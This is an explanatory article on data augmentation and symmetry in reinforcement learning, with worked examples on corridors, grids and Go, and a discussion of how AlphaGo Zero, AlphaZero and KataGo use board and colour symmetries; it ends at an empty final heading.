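# Data Augmentation in Reinforcement Learning: Game Symmetries and Visual Randomisation

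## What are data augmentation and invariance in reinforcement learning?

Data augmentation in reinforcement learning means training an agent on transformed copies of experience, which show situations the agent did not encounter. A program learning Go can study each of its positions again with the board rotated by 90 degrees. A robot learning from a camera can study each frame again with the picture shifted a few pixels sideways or the walls recoloured. The usual purpose is invariance, which means that the agent's output should stay the same when its input changes in a way that makes no difference to the task. Much of the practice came from image recognition, which is simpler because each picture has only a label, while an agent's experience also includes actions and their consequences.

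### States, actions and learning targets

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. Suppose a robot is in a corridor of four squares, with a charger at one end. The *state* is what the robot needs to know to choose well, which here is its own square and which end the charger is at. It has two *actions*, a step left and a step right. Reaching the charger earns a *reward* of 10 and ends the episode, and every other step earns 0. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, and the goal is to find the policy that collects the most reward over time. The standard name for the states, actions, rewards and rules for how the state changes, taken together, is a Markov decision process (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021, *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state and action contain all the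 information needed to predict the next state and reward, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

Later rewards usually count for less than immediate ones. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward that arrives one step later is worth nine tenths as much. The *Q-function*, or critic, estimates the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state. Suppose the charger is on square 4. Stepping right from square 3 is worth 10. Stepping right from square 2 is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Stepping left from square 2 wastes two moves, so it is worth only 7.29.

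The robot does not know these numbers at the start. It works towards them one step at a time. After stepping right from square 2 to square 3 and receiving nothing, it computes a *learning target*, the reward it received plus the discounted Q-value of the next state:

target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward, γ the discount factor, s′ the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. If the robot's best current estimate for square 3 is 6, the target is 5.4, which is too low but better than an initial guess of zero. The robot then moves its estimate for "square 2, right" towards 5.4. Textbooks such as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) call this rule Q-learning. The target contains one of the robot's own estimates, so an error about one state can spread to the states that lead to it. Most of the work that follows uses a neural network instead of a table of Q-values,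 so adjusting the estimate for one picture also shifts the estimates for others.

### From labels to transitions

An image classifier trains on labelled pictures. A mirrored photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so the mirrored copy can keep the old label and enlarge the training set without new labelling. AlexNet, the network that transformed image classification in 2012, relied on random crops, horizontal flips and colour changes that multiplied its training set by 2,048. *A survey on Image Data Augmentation for Deep Learning* (Shorten and Khoshgoftaar, 2019) reports that AlexNet's creators credited these changes with cutting the error rate by more than 1%. The survey defines the "safety" of an augmentation as how likely it is to preserve the label. Rotation is safe for telling cats from dogs but unsafe for reading digits, since half a turn makes a 6 into a 9. Safety also depends on degree,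 because any image operation will change the label if taken far enough.

An agent's experience consists of transitions rather than labelled examples. Each transition records a state, an action, a reward and the next state, which must be consistent with one another. In the earlier example, the robot stepped right from square 2 to square 3. Mirroring the corridor puts the charger on the left and makes the robot move from square 3 to square 2, so the recorded action must change from "right" to "left". The reward stays 0 because the charger moves with the corridor, and the mirrored robot reaches it only if the original robot did. If a copy instead shifted the robot one square to the right but left the charger on square 4, the step would end on the charger and the reward would have to change to 10. Corrado and Hanna (2023), in *Understanding when Dynamics-Invariant Data Augmentations Benefit Model-Free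 Reinforcement Learning Updates*, call a transition valid if the task's own rules could have produced it.

Researchers have found several ways to handle this demand. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which covers agents that take images as input, sorts these methods by how much of the record they change.

*Observation augmentation* changes the image but keeps the action and reward the same. It includes most common image operations, such as cropping, changing colours, adding noise, erasing patches and blending in a second image. Flips and rotations are poorly suited because control tasks are sensitive to angle, so the original action may no longer be correct. Ma and colleagues argue more generally that the altered image must stay close to the original for the original action and reward to remain correct, which limits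 how varied the augmented images can be.

*Transition augmentation* changes an observation together with the training signals attached to it. One method, MixReg, blends two observations in the proportions λ and 1 − λ, and their rewards or state values in the same proportions. Rotating a Go position together with its recommended move also fits this description, though the survey does not cover board games.

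*Trajectory augmentation* produces whole sequences of events. In PlayVirtual, a network compresses the current picture into a short code, and a learned model predicts the codes, rather than the pictures, that would follow if the agent took randomly chosen actions. Another model then works backwards from the last code, and training penalises any mismatch between the code it reaches and the original.

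### Invariance and equivariance on a Go board

In Go, two players place stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid, and the rules do not depend on which side of the board is up. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes a network that takes a position and returns a probability for each move and a value, which is the expected result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

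Suppose that for some position the correct value is 0.6 and the best move is on the third line from the left and the fourth from the bottom. Turn the board clockwise by 90 degrees. The player to move is exactly as well off as before, so the value must still be 0.6. The best move, however, now lies on the fourth line from the left and the seventeenth from the bottom. The value is *invariant*, since it stays the same when the input turns. The best move is *equivariant*: it turns in step with the input. With g for the rotation, V for the value and π for the policy:

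V(g·s) = V(s)

π(g·a | g·s) = π(a | s)

A Q-function takes both a state and an action, so a symmetry g must be applied to both: Q(g·s, g·a) = Q(s, a). If the board were rotated but the move were not, the agent would play on the wrong point, so "treat equivalent positions alike" is too loose an instruction for a policy.

A square board has eight symmetries, four rotations (including the one by zero degrees) and four reflections, which together form the dihedral group of order 8. Positions that these symmetries turn into one another form an *orbit*. Most Go positions belong to an orbit of eight, but the empty board is alone in its orbit because every symmetry leaves it unchanged. More generally, a *symmetry of a task* is a transformation of states and actions that leaves the rewards and transition dynamics unchanged. Chess lacks the symmetries of its board, as Silver and colleagues point out,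 because pawns only move forward and castling differs between kingside and queenside.

Connect Four has a single mirror symmetry, which makes it a simple example of correct augmentation. *BRExIt* (2022), a paper on self-play learning with models of the opponent, stores a mirrored copy of every position. The copy swaps columns 1, 2 and 3 with columns 7, 6 and 5, swaps the probabilities that the program should learn for each column in the same way, and leaves the value target unchanged.

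That last step holds however a program computes its value target. Silver and colleagues train the value towards the final result of the game. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, instead use a one-step target. They take the value of every position one move ahead, reverse its sign because the opponent moves next, and choose the highest. Both targets estimate who is winning, which a rotation does not change. Boige and colleagues' network outputs only a value, so a rotated copy of a training example would contain no move to rotate.

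### Two aims: less experience and unseen conditions

People augment an agent's data for two reasons. The first is *sample efficiency*, which means reaching good performance with less experience. Corrado and Hanna trained an agent to reach a random goal on a plane. For each real transition, they added one copy with the agent moved to another spot, and the agent learned nearly as fast as one that had collected eight times as much real experience. The copies can help because they can lie outside the regions that an agent's policy tends to keep visiting. This benefit matters less when real experience is plentiful. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) describes the eight board symmetries as a natural way to get more out of each game, but leaves them out because its training data is already abundant.

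The other aim is *generalisation*, which means performing well in conditions not seen in training. In the Procgen benchmark, a set of video games with automatically generated levels, an agent usually trains on 200 levels of a game and is then tested on the full range of levels. The *generalisation gap* is its performance in the training environments minus its performance in unseen ones. Kirk and colleagues warn against judging an agent by the gap alone, since an agent that acts at random in both sets of environments has a gap of zero.

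Sample efficiency and generalisation require different kinds of augmented images. For sample efficiency, Ma and colleagues set a condition called optimality invariance, which means that altering the image must not change the Q-value of any action, the state value or the policy. Cropping the edges of an image meets this condition if the robot is in the middle. For generalisation, they describe "prior-based diversity", in which the designer knows roughly what will vary later, such as the background colour, and varies it heavily in the training images. Such strong augmentation makes Q-value estimates noisier and can destabilise learning.

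Scores that Ma and colleagues collected for a simulated ball-in-cup task show that an agent can learn quickly and still depend on the background. After 500,000 steps, a standard algorithm learning from unaltered images scored 312, while DrQ, which trains on images shifted at random by a few pixels, scored 863. With natural video in place of the usual background, DrQ fell to 318, while SVEA, a method built for strong augmentation, scored 871. The figures come from different papers, so small differences between them mean little, but DrQ's drop is large.

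### Altering the data and altering the environment

To train a robot to ignore wall colours, a designer can recolour the walls in the stored images or in the simulator before the robot starts. The latter is a form of *domain randomisation*, which randomises a simulator's appearance or physics in each episode. The two methods produce different experience, but Kirk and colleagues treat them together because both bring the training data closer to what the agent will meet later, and both work best when the designer knows what will vary.

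When a stored image is recoloured, the recorded action is still the one the robot chose when it saw the original colours, and the recorded outcome is still the result of that action. In a recoloured simulator, the robot has to act under the new colours. If they confuse it, its mistakes lead to states that the old data may not contain, and it can learn from them. The simulator also computes each reward and next state afresh, so they match the new conditions. Designers can therefore change the physics as well as the appearance. For example, they can make an object heavier and simulate how it moves, which they cannot work out by applying a filter to a stored image.

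Data augmentation with stored copies requires no access to the simulator's internal settings. Ma and colleagues distinguish it from randomisation on this basis, since augmentation changes observations after the simulator has rendered them. The distinction is less sharp over a whole training run, because augmentation changes what the agent learns, which changes how it behaves and what real experience it collects next. Kirk and colleagues note that increasing either augmentation or randomisation makes optimisation harder, and often greatly reduces sample efficiency.

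### Other ways to obtain an invariance

*Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) describes augmentation as a change to the data distribution that encourages a symmetry only indirectly. Augmentation does not change the network itself, and a Go network trained on all eight versions of a position may still value them slightly differently. Several other methods act on the inputs, the training objective or the network's structure, and many systems combine them with augmentation.

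- Averaging over transformed inputs means asking the network several times, as in *Playing Go without Game Tree Search Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), where the program passes each position through its network in all eight orientations and combines the results.
- Canonicalisation turns every input into one standard orientation before the network sees it, so that all the members of an orbit arrive as the same input.
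- An added loss penalises disagreement directly: DrAC, one of the methods in the survey by Ma and colleagues, charges the agent for any difference between its policies, and between its value estimates, on the original and the altered image.
- A symmetric network has the property in its weights, and *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014) obtained one by forcing weights that mirror each other to be equal, which cut the number of parameters about eightfold.

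## When does a transformed experience remain true to the task?

Rotating a Go position or mirroring a corridor gives experience that the task itself could have produced. Two conditions on a task's rules guarantee this. They also guarantee that an action and its transformed copy have the same long-term value. Image changes such as small shifts need a separate condition because they alter the picture but not the action.

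### Two conditions on a transformation

In the notation of Markov decision processes, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and R(s, a) is the expected reward. Let g be a transformation that matches states with states and actions with actions, one to one, as a rotation does. It is a symmetry of the task if, for all states and actions,

P(gs′ | gs, ga) = P(s′ | s, a)

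R(gs, ga) = R(s, a)

The transition condition requires that a transformed action in a transformed state leads to the transformed outcome with the same probability as in the original. The reward condition requires that the transformed action earns the same reward as the original. The mirrored corridor meets both conditions. If its floor sloped so that the robot sometimes slid to the left, the transition condition would fail, because the mirrored experience would show the robot sliding to the right. If a charger on the left gave a reward of 5 and a charger on the right gave 10, the reward condition would fail.

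The same transformation g has to apply to every part of the record. Rotating a state by 90 degrees and its next state by 180 produces a transition that the rules do not allow, even if each rotation is a symmetry of the game.

### Why equivalent actions have equal value

In *Symmetry in Markov Decision Processes and Its Implications* (2001), Zinkevich and Balch defined symmetry as an equivalence between state-action pairs and proposed copying learned values from one pair to its equivalents. In *Symmetries and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2001), Ravindran and Barto proved a more general result by induction, and their method gives a short proof for symmetries.

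The proof uses value iteration, which computes the optimal Q-function, Q*, when the rules are known. It starts with zero for every pair and repeatedly looks one step further ahead:

Q₀(s, a) = 0

Qₘ₊₁(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Qₘ(s′, a′)

The sum runs over the next states s′ and the maximum over the actions a′. If rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, these estimates converge to Q*.

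Suppose that after m rounds Qₘ(gs, ga) = Qₘ(s, a) for every pair. This is certainly true at the start, when every entry is zero. Because g is one to one, every possible next state is gs′ for exactly one s′, and every action is ga′ for exactly one a′. The next estimate for the transformed pair is therefore

Qₘ₊₁(gs, ga) = R(gs, ga) + γ Σ P(gs′ | gs, ga) · max Qₘ(gs′, ga′)

By the reward condition, R(gs, ga) equals R(s, a). By the transition condition, P(gs′ | gs, ga) equals P(s′ | s, a). By the supposition, Qₘ(gs′, ga′) equals Qₘ(s′, a′). After these replacements the right-hand side is exactly Qₘ₊₁(s, a), so the equality holds in every round and also in the limit:

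Q*(gs, ga) = Q*(s, a)

Therefore, if a is a best action in s, then ga is a best action in gs, so an agent can act optimally with an equivariant policy.

An agent in training does not yet have an optimal policy, so its critic estimates something other than Q*. *Reinforcement Learning Using Known Invariances* (Cioba, Kayal and colleagues, 2026) covers this case for tasks with a fixed number of steps. The paper works backwards from the last step to show that every equivariant policy, good or bad, has an invariant Q-function. A policy that is not equivariant may not have one. For example, if a robot turns left well and right badly, mirrored situations have different values under its current policy.

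### A grid with nine cells

A robot on a 3 × 3 grid can move up, down, left or right. If it tries to move off the grid, it stays where it is. Entering the goal cell gives a reward of 10, after which the robot stays there and receives no further reward. The discount factor is 0.9. Nine cells with four moves each make 36 state-action pairs.

With the goal in the centre, all eight board symmetries meet both conditions, and the 36 pairs fall into six orbits:

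| Position and move | Pairs in the orbit | Q* |
|---|---|---|
| On the goal, any move | 4 | 0 |
| Middle of a side, towards the goal | 4 | 10 |
| Middle of a side, towards a corner | 8 | 8.1 |
| Middle of a side, off the grid | 4 | 9 |
| Corner, towards the middle of a side | 8 | 9 |
| Corner, off the grid | 8 | 8.1 |

The grid has eight symmetries, but the saving is only sixfold because some steps lie on a mirror line. For example, reflecting the grid top to bottom does not change a step from the left-hand middle cell to the centre, so that step has four distinct versions instead of eight.

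Mirror lines also affect the policy. A robot in the top left corner has two equally good moves, right and down. Reflection in the diagonal through that corner leaves the robot in place but swaps the two moves, so a policy that always picks "right" is optimal but not equivariant. A policy that picks each move with probability one half is both optimal and equivariant.

If the goal is in the top right corner instead, only two of the eight symmetries remain valid, the rotation by zero degrees and the reflection in the diagonal through the goal. The reflection swaps up with right and down with left, so no pair is its own mirror image, and the 36 pairs form 18 orbits of two. A program that still used all eight symmetries would store false experience. For example, the step right from the top middle cell enters the goal and earns 10. Rotated clockwise by 90 degrees, it becomes a step down from the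 right-hand middle cell, away from the goal, which earns nothing but would be recorded with a reward of 10.

That copy is still usable if the designer knows how rewards work and changes the 10 to 0. The movement itself obeys the rules, and Corrado and Hanna study such augmentations, which they call dynamics-invariant. The corrected copy adds a fact about a different step, whose Q-value is 8.1, so the agent cannot treat the two steps as the same.

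Making the goal part of the state restores all eight symmetries. Each state now gives the positions of the robot and the goal, and a rotation moves both. There are 81 states and 324 state-action pairs, which form 45 orbits. *Coordinated Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Symmetry Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does the equivalent for a walking robot. Mirroring the robot's state swaps its left and right limbs and reverses the commanded sideways speed, though a real robot's two sides rarely match exactly. The larger symmetry group helps an agent that has to reach goals in many places. If the goal never leaves the corner, the agent still has 18 orbits to learn about, because the other 27 have goals outside the corners.

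### Merging equivalent pairs into a smaller task

Ravindran and Barto used a larger grid with a corner goal to show how a symmetry can shrink a task. They map it onto a smaller task in which each cell and its mirror image become a single cell. They call the map a *homomorphism* if it preserves rewards and the total probability of moving into each merged cell. It can rename actions differently in different states, so "right" in one cell and "up" in its mirror image become the same move. Earlier methods merged two cells only if moves with the same name had equivalent effects, so they could not reduce this grid. A solution to the small task gives a solution to the original one. When several original moves have merged into one, Ravindran and Barto divide the merged move's probability equally among them, so the robot in the corner chooses each of its two moves half the time.

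Homomorphisms also cover reductions that do not come from a symmetry. In a grid where every cell in the top row is a goal, only the distance to the top matters, so a homomorphism can merge each row into a single cell. No symmetry maps a cell at the end of a row to one in the middle, because a sideways move can hit a wall only from the end.

Many tasks are only nearly symmetric. Ravindran and Barto, in *Approximate Homomorphisms*, give the example of a corner-goal grid where a step right succeeds with probability 0.9 and a step up with probability 0.8. A failed step leaves the robot in place. They merge the mirrored pairs anyway, average their behaviour, and prove a limit on how much value the resulting policy can lose:

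loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) · (Kr + γ/(1 − γ) · δ · Kp/2)

Kr is the largest error in expected reward that the averaging introduces, Kp is the largest total error in the transition probabilities, and δ is the range of rewards in the merged task. For the 3 × 3 grid, with a reward of 10 and a discount factor γ of 0.9, Kr is 0.5, Kp is 0.1 and δ is 8.5, so the limit is 86.5. No policy can lose more than 10 in this task, so that limit is useless. The actual loss is zero because every shortest route from a given cell needs the same number of steps right and the same number up, and their order makes no difference. The formula is more informative for short-sighted agents, with a limit of 3.7 at γ = 0.5.

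### How much experience a symmetry can save

If a program learns one value for each orbit, the number of orbits should determine how much experience it needs. Cioba and colleagues prove a version of this for Q-learning with a table. Their program keeps a count for every state-action pair and adds a bonus to the estimates of rarely tried pairs so that it explores them. After each real step, it updates every pair in the same orbit, which amounts to data augmentation with all the symmetric copies.

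The proof limits the *regret*, the total reward that the program loses during learning compared with an optimal policy. After n visits to a pair, the exploration bonus is proportional to 1/√n, and the sum of these bonuses limits most of the regret. Suppose the program makes K visits to a table with N entries. The sum is largest when the visits are spread evenly, K/N to each entry. Each entry then contributes about 2√(K/N), and all of them together contribute 2√(NK). If the program updates whole orbits, every member of an orbit has the same count, so N becomes the number of orbits. The full result is that regret grows no faster than

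√(H⁴ · N · T · ι)

where H is the number of steps in an episode, T the total number of steps, and ι a logarithmic term. For the grid with a central goal, N falls from 36 to 6. The limit on regret falls by a factor of √6, about 2.4, for a given amount of experience. The average regret per step falls as √(N/T), so the experience that guarantees a given average falls sixfold. These are upper limits, and a program may do better than its limit with or without symmetry.

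Tables are impractical for large tasks, so Cioba and colleagues also analyse a method based on kernels. A kernel scores how similar two state-action pairs are, and the program uses these scores to predict the value of one pair from what happened at others. They average the kernel over all the symmetries, so that pairs in one orbit count as identical. The limit on regret then falls in proportion to the number of symmetries, rather than its square root. This is partly because the kernel method starts from a weaker guarantee, since its limit when applied to a table grows with the number of pairs rather than the square root of that number.

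The kernel result requires exact symmetries that the designer knows in advance. The rewards and transition probabilities must also be functions that the averaged kernel can represent. The result further assumes that the kernel's components shrink in importance quickly enough. The number of symmetries is part of this assumption, so some of the gain comes from the assumption itself. Cioba and colleagues consider this assumption mild and note that many common kernels satisfy it.

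They tested the method on Frozen Lake, in which an agent crosses a grid to a goal without falling into holes. The state included the positions of the agent, the goal and four holes, so all eight board symmetries applied. In one version, every episode used the same layout in a random orientation. In the other, the start and the holes also changed. Over 20 runs of 2,000 episodes, the averaged kernel gave lower regret than an ordinary one in both versions. Agents using it also earned more reward on 40 test layouts, although performance was still improving when training stopped. The averaged kernel also gave lower regret on a task of placing eight units on an 8 × 8 grid. The gap was sometimes smaller than the theory predicts for long training, and the basic algorithm becomes too slow beyond a couple of thousand samples.

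*Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts episodes instead. Mazouz, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent on a ring of nodes, where every rotation is a symmetry. With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of episodes in which the agent falls short of the optimum by more than ε is, up to logarithmic factors, at most

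H² · C · |S| · |A| / (|G| · ε²) · ln(1/δ)

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, C is the largest number of states that can follow any one action, and |G| is the number of rotations. On a ring with 40 nodes, symmetry cuts the limit by a factor of 40.

Their theorem for other tasks reduces the limit too much. It divides the limit by the product of the orbit sizes of states, actions and successor states, as if a program could merge states and actions separately. In the grid with a central goal, the nine cells form three orbits and the four moves form one, which would leave three entries to learn. The table of Q-values above contains four different numbers, so three entries are too few. A symmetry acts on the state and the action together, so the number of entries to learn is the number of orbits of state-action pairs.

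The ring experiments show large savings, but not in the proportion the formula suggests. With 5 nodes, Mazouz and colleagues found no benefit, as the ordinary learner needed 281 steps and the symmetric one 290. With 30 nodes the figures were 3,016 and 997, a factor of three, and with 40 nodes they were 177,334 and 2,157, a factor of 82. The jump at 40 nodes probably reflects difficulty in training the ordinary network, which the count of orbits does not measure. On a 5 × 5 Rubik's cube, the ordinary learner solved 43% of cases, a program that first turned the cube to a standard orientation solved 84%, and one with a symmetric network solved 81%.

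In these experiments the symmetry was exact by construction, whereas a network that trains on rotated copies may learn it only roughly. Symmetric copies can add only states in the same orbits as those already visited. Rotation can supply the other three corners of the grid, for example, only if the robot has visited one. Corrado and Hanna found that in tasks with rare rewards, adding a wider range of states and actions often helped much more than adding more rewarded experience.

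### When only the image changes

An image change that keeps the recorded action has to be *optimality-invariant*. For an image transformation f, Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020), in *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, who introduced DrQ, write this condition as

Q(f(s, ν), a) = Q(s, a)

for every state s, every action a and every allowed setting ν, such as "three pixels left and two up". If a symmetry of the task leaves every action as it is, the proof above shows that it meets this condition. The reverse is not true, since the condition concerns only values. Two pictures can have the same Q-values even though different things happen next.

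The condition also allows the pictures in a transition to be transformed differently, whereas a Go board must be rotated the same way before and after a move. DrQ can shift the current picture to the left and the next one to the right, because neither shift should affect any value. But when several frames together make up one state, they must all shift by the same amount, because they show motion. Otherwise, a stationary object would appear to be moving.

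A small shift usually satisfies the condition. Kostrikov and colleagues pad an 84 × 84 image by four pixels on each side, repeating its border pixels, and then crop a random 84 × 84 window. Everything visible moves together, so a robot arm stays in the same position relative to its target. If the camera never moves, the task never produces such a picture, and the condition rests on the designer's judgement that it still shows the same situation. That judgement can be wrong if the crop removes something important, or if the target is out of view and the robot's position in the frame is the only clue to how far away the target is. In the second case, a four-pixel shift changes the apparent distance, and the condition holds only approximately.

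Flipping a picture left to right without flipping the action fails in any task where left and right matter. In the four-square corridor, a robot on square 2 with the charger at the right-hand end has a Q-value of 9 for stepping right and 7.29 for stepping left. The flipped picture shows the robot on square 3 with the charger at the left-hand end, where stepping right is worth only 7.29. If the stored action remains "right", training pushes that value towards 9. If the charger is equally often at either end and the program flips half of its pictures, the estimates for both actions settle at the average, 8.145, and no longer favour moving towards the charger. Flipping the action along with the picture solves the problem.

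Recolouring the picture alone keeps an experience true to the task only if the changed colours carry no information the agent needs. Suppose opening a green door earns a reward of 10 and opening a red door earns nothing. Swapping the colours but keeping the recorded action and reward teaches the agent that the red door earns the reward. Turning both doors grey is also harmful because the two situations then look the same, and the best estimate for either door is 5. Recolouring only the walls avoids these problems. If the task includes an instruction, such as "go to the green door", the instruction is part of the state, like the goal's position on the grid. Swapping red and green in both the picture and the instruction is then a symmetry, so the recorded action and reward remain correct.

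## How have the symmetries of Go and other games been used to make training data?

Neural networks for Go used the board's symmetries long before the program AlphaGo made such networks famous. In 1994 Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski trained a small network by self-play, in which a program generates its data by playing against itself. The network predicted which player would own each point at the end of the game. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) recount in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that it exploited rotations, reflections and the swapping of black and white, and that it beat a simple handcrafted program called Wally. It used shared weights to do this, whereas most later programs applied the symmetries to the training data.

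Maddison and colleagues trained their network to predict the next human move in 27.4 million positions from games on an internet Go server. Each time the training program picked a position, it also applied one of the eight board symmetries at random, so the network could train on different orientations of a position without eight copies being stored. A ten-layer version predicted 55% of the moves in the training games and 54.5% in unseen games. The small difference means that the network had memorised very little. The random symmetries may have helped, but Maddison and colleagues give no figure for training without them, and 27 million positions are hard to memorise for a network with about two million parameters.

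### Eight versions of one position

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero without any human games, starting from random play and continuing through three days of self-play. Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible moves and uses a neural network to evaluate the positions at the ends of the branches. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, each following one path down the tree to a new position. The search gives more simulations to promising moves, so a move's share of the simulations is usually a better guide to its quality than the network's initial estimate.

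For every turn of every game, the program stores a record with three parts, (s, π, z):

- s is the position, including its recent history.
- π is the list of search probabilities, with one entry for each of the 361 points and one for passing.
- z is the winner, written as +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost.

The network takes s and returns its own move probabilities p and value v. Training adjusts its weights to reduce

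(z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term pulls the value towards the actual result, and the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search.

Suppose that, early in a game, 960 of the 1,600 simulations start with a move at (4, 3), the fourth line from the left and the third from the bottom. The other 640 start with a move at (16, 16). The search probabilities are then 0.6 and 0.4. If the program turns the board clockwise by 90 degrees, it has to move the 0.6 to (3, 16) and the 0.4 to (16, 4). The entry for passing stays where it is, since a pass has no location, and z stays the same. The eight symmetries send (4, 3) to eight different points:

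| Change to the board | Where (x, y) goes | Where (4, 3) goes |
|---|---|---|
| None | (x, y) | (4, 3) |
| Clockwise by 90° | (y, 20 − x) | (3, 16) |
| Clockwise by 180° | (20 − x, 20 − y) | (16, 17) |
| Clockwise by 270° | (20 − y, x) | (17, 4) |
| Mirrored left to right | (20 − x, y) | (16, 3) |
| Mirrored top to bottom | (x, 20 − y) | (4, 17) |
| Mirrored in the rising diagonal | (y, x) | (3, 4) |
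| Mirrored in the falling diagonal | (20 − y, 20 − x) | (17, 16) |

Points on a diagonal or a centre line have only four images under the board's symmetries, and the centre point has one. The 361 points form 55 orbits, so there are 55 places for the first stone that are not equivalent by symmetry.

Rotating a Go position also means rotating its history. Go forbids certain repetitions of earlier positions, so the network receives the last eight positions as well as the current player's colour. Sixteen grids of ones and zeros show where each player's stones were in those eight positions. All 16 grids must rotate by the same amount, just as stacked camera frames must shift together.

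### Random orientations during the search

AlphaGo Zero also used the symmetries while choosing its moves. When a simulation reached a new position s, called a leaf, the program picked one of the eight symmetries, d, at random and showed the network the transformed board:

(d(p), v) = f(d(s))

The network f returns move probabilities for the transformed board, which is why the left-hand side contains d(p). The program reverses the transformation to get p and leaves the value unchanged. For example, if the program had rotated the board clockwise and the network gave a probability of 0.4 to (3, 16), the search would record 0.4 for (4, 3).

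Since training on rotated copies makes a network only roughly invariant, it might give some position 0.65 in four orientations and 0.55 in the other four. A single random evaluation then misses the average of 0.60 by 0.05, in one direction or the other. But the search does not rely on a single evaluation. It scores a move by the mean value of the N leaves it has reached through that move:

Q(s, a) = (1/N) Σ V(s′)

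Each leaf gets its own random orientation. If the typical error per leaf is 0.05 and the errors are independent, the typical error in the mean of 100 leaves is 0.05/√100, or 0.005. Averaging would remove less of the error if the program always used the same orientation, because the leaves below a move share most of their stones and the network's errors on them would tend to be similar. Using one random orientation takes one network evaluation per leaf, while averaging every leaf over all eight orientations would take eight.

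Averaging over orientations does not remove mistakes that the network makes in every orientation. If the correct value of the position above is 0.3, the average is still 0.60. The move probabilities improve less than the values, because the program sets them once for each position, in whichever orientation it picked.

### Why black and white are not quite interchangeable

Swapping the colours of all the stones, and the player to move, gives an almost equivalent position. The difference comes from *komi*, the points that White receives as compensation for moving second, typically 7.5. Suppose a game ends with Black holding 184 points of the board and White 177. Black loses by half a point after komi. With the colours swapped, White holds 184 points and wins by 14.5. The side with the larger area now wins instead of losing, so a colour-swapped copy that still recorded a loss for that side would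 be wrong. A lead of 40 points would win with either colour, so the symmetry is a good approximation in lopsided positions and a poor one in close games.

Silver and colleagues handled colour symmetry through the network's input rather than by adding colour-swapped copies to the training data. The first set of grids always shows the stones of the player to move, and the second set shows the opponent's. Two positions that differ only in colour therefore give the network the same input, except for one further grid that contains ones if Black is to move and zeros if White is. This canonicalises the colours, while the further grid lets the network learn what difference komi makes.

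KataGo, an open-source Go program, makes the colour symmetry exact. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) gives the network the komi as a number, counted from the current player's side. Swapping the colours and reversing the komi's sign gives an equivalent game, and the network receives exactly the same input for both. Adding the goal's position to the state restored the symmetries of the grid example in the previous section in the same way. Wu also varied the komi between training games so that the network could learn its effect. He usually drew it from a normal distribution with mean 7 and standard deviation 1, but in 5% of games the standard deviation was 10.

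### AlphaZero without the symmetries

AlphaZero extended AlphaGo Zero's method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess), which lack Go's symmetries. Silver, Hubert and colleagues wanted one algorithm for all three games, so in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018) they removed both uses of symmetry, even for Go. AlphaZero did not rotate or reflect positions, either in its training data or when evaluating them during search.

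AlphaZero still won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero. That is a lead of about 78 points on the Elo scale, which converts winning chances into rating differences. Silver and colleagues had reported a match in their 2017 preprint in which AlphaZero won 60 games out of 100. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes the result as a slight improvement on AlphaGo Zero by a program that does not exploit Go's symmetries.

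The match proves that a program can reach superhuman strength at Go without rotated copies. As a measurement of what the copies are worth, it is poor evidence, because the two programs differed in several other ways:

| | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry in training and search | Yes | No |
| Training time for Go | 3 days | 13 days |
| Training steps | 700,000 | 700,000 |
| Positions per step | 2,048 | 4,096 |
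| Simulations per move in self-play | 1,600 | 800 |
| Network that generates the games | Best so far | Latest |

AlphaZero trained on twice as many positions as AlphaGo Zero in the same number of steps. It also always played with its latest network, while AlphaGo Zero switched to a new network only after that network had won more than 55% of 400 test games. Any of these changes could have made up for the loss of the symmetries. AlphaZero also did not play the strongest AlphaGo Zero, a larger version that had trained for 40 days and 3.1 million steps.

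The supplement to the 2018 paper gives a closer comparison, between AlphaZero and a version of it that used the symmetries. Without them, self-play produced training positions at about an eighth of the rate, so the same number of training steps took about eight times as long. DeepMind could manage this because it had 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips generating games. For a group with a few graphics cards, needing eight times as much self-play could make the project impossible.

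Silver and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero's use of symmetry as generating "eight times as much data", which is correct as a count of positions but overstates the amount of new information. Wu points out that the value network is short of data because each game provides only one noisy result, a win or a loss. All eight versions of a game carry that same result. If Black was winning but lost because of a blunder on move 200, every copy of the position at move 150 wrongly suggests that Black was losing. Only more games can average out such errors. The copies do show the network the same shapes in seven further orientations, which it would otherwise have to learn separately.

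AlphaZero's search also explains part of its success. The search averages the network's evaluations of many leaf positions, and Silver and colleagues argue that the errors in these evaluations tend to cancel in a large subtree. Evaluating positions in random orientations makes the errors less alike, but errors on different positions already cancel to some extent.

### What KataGo does

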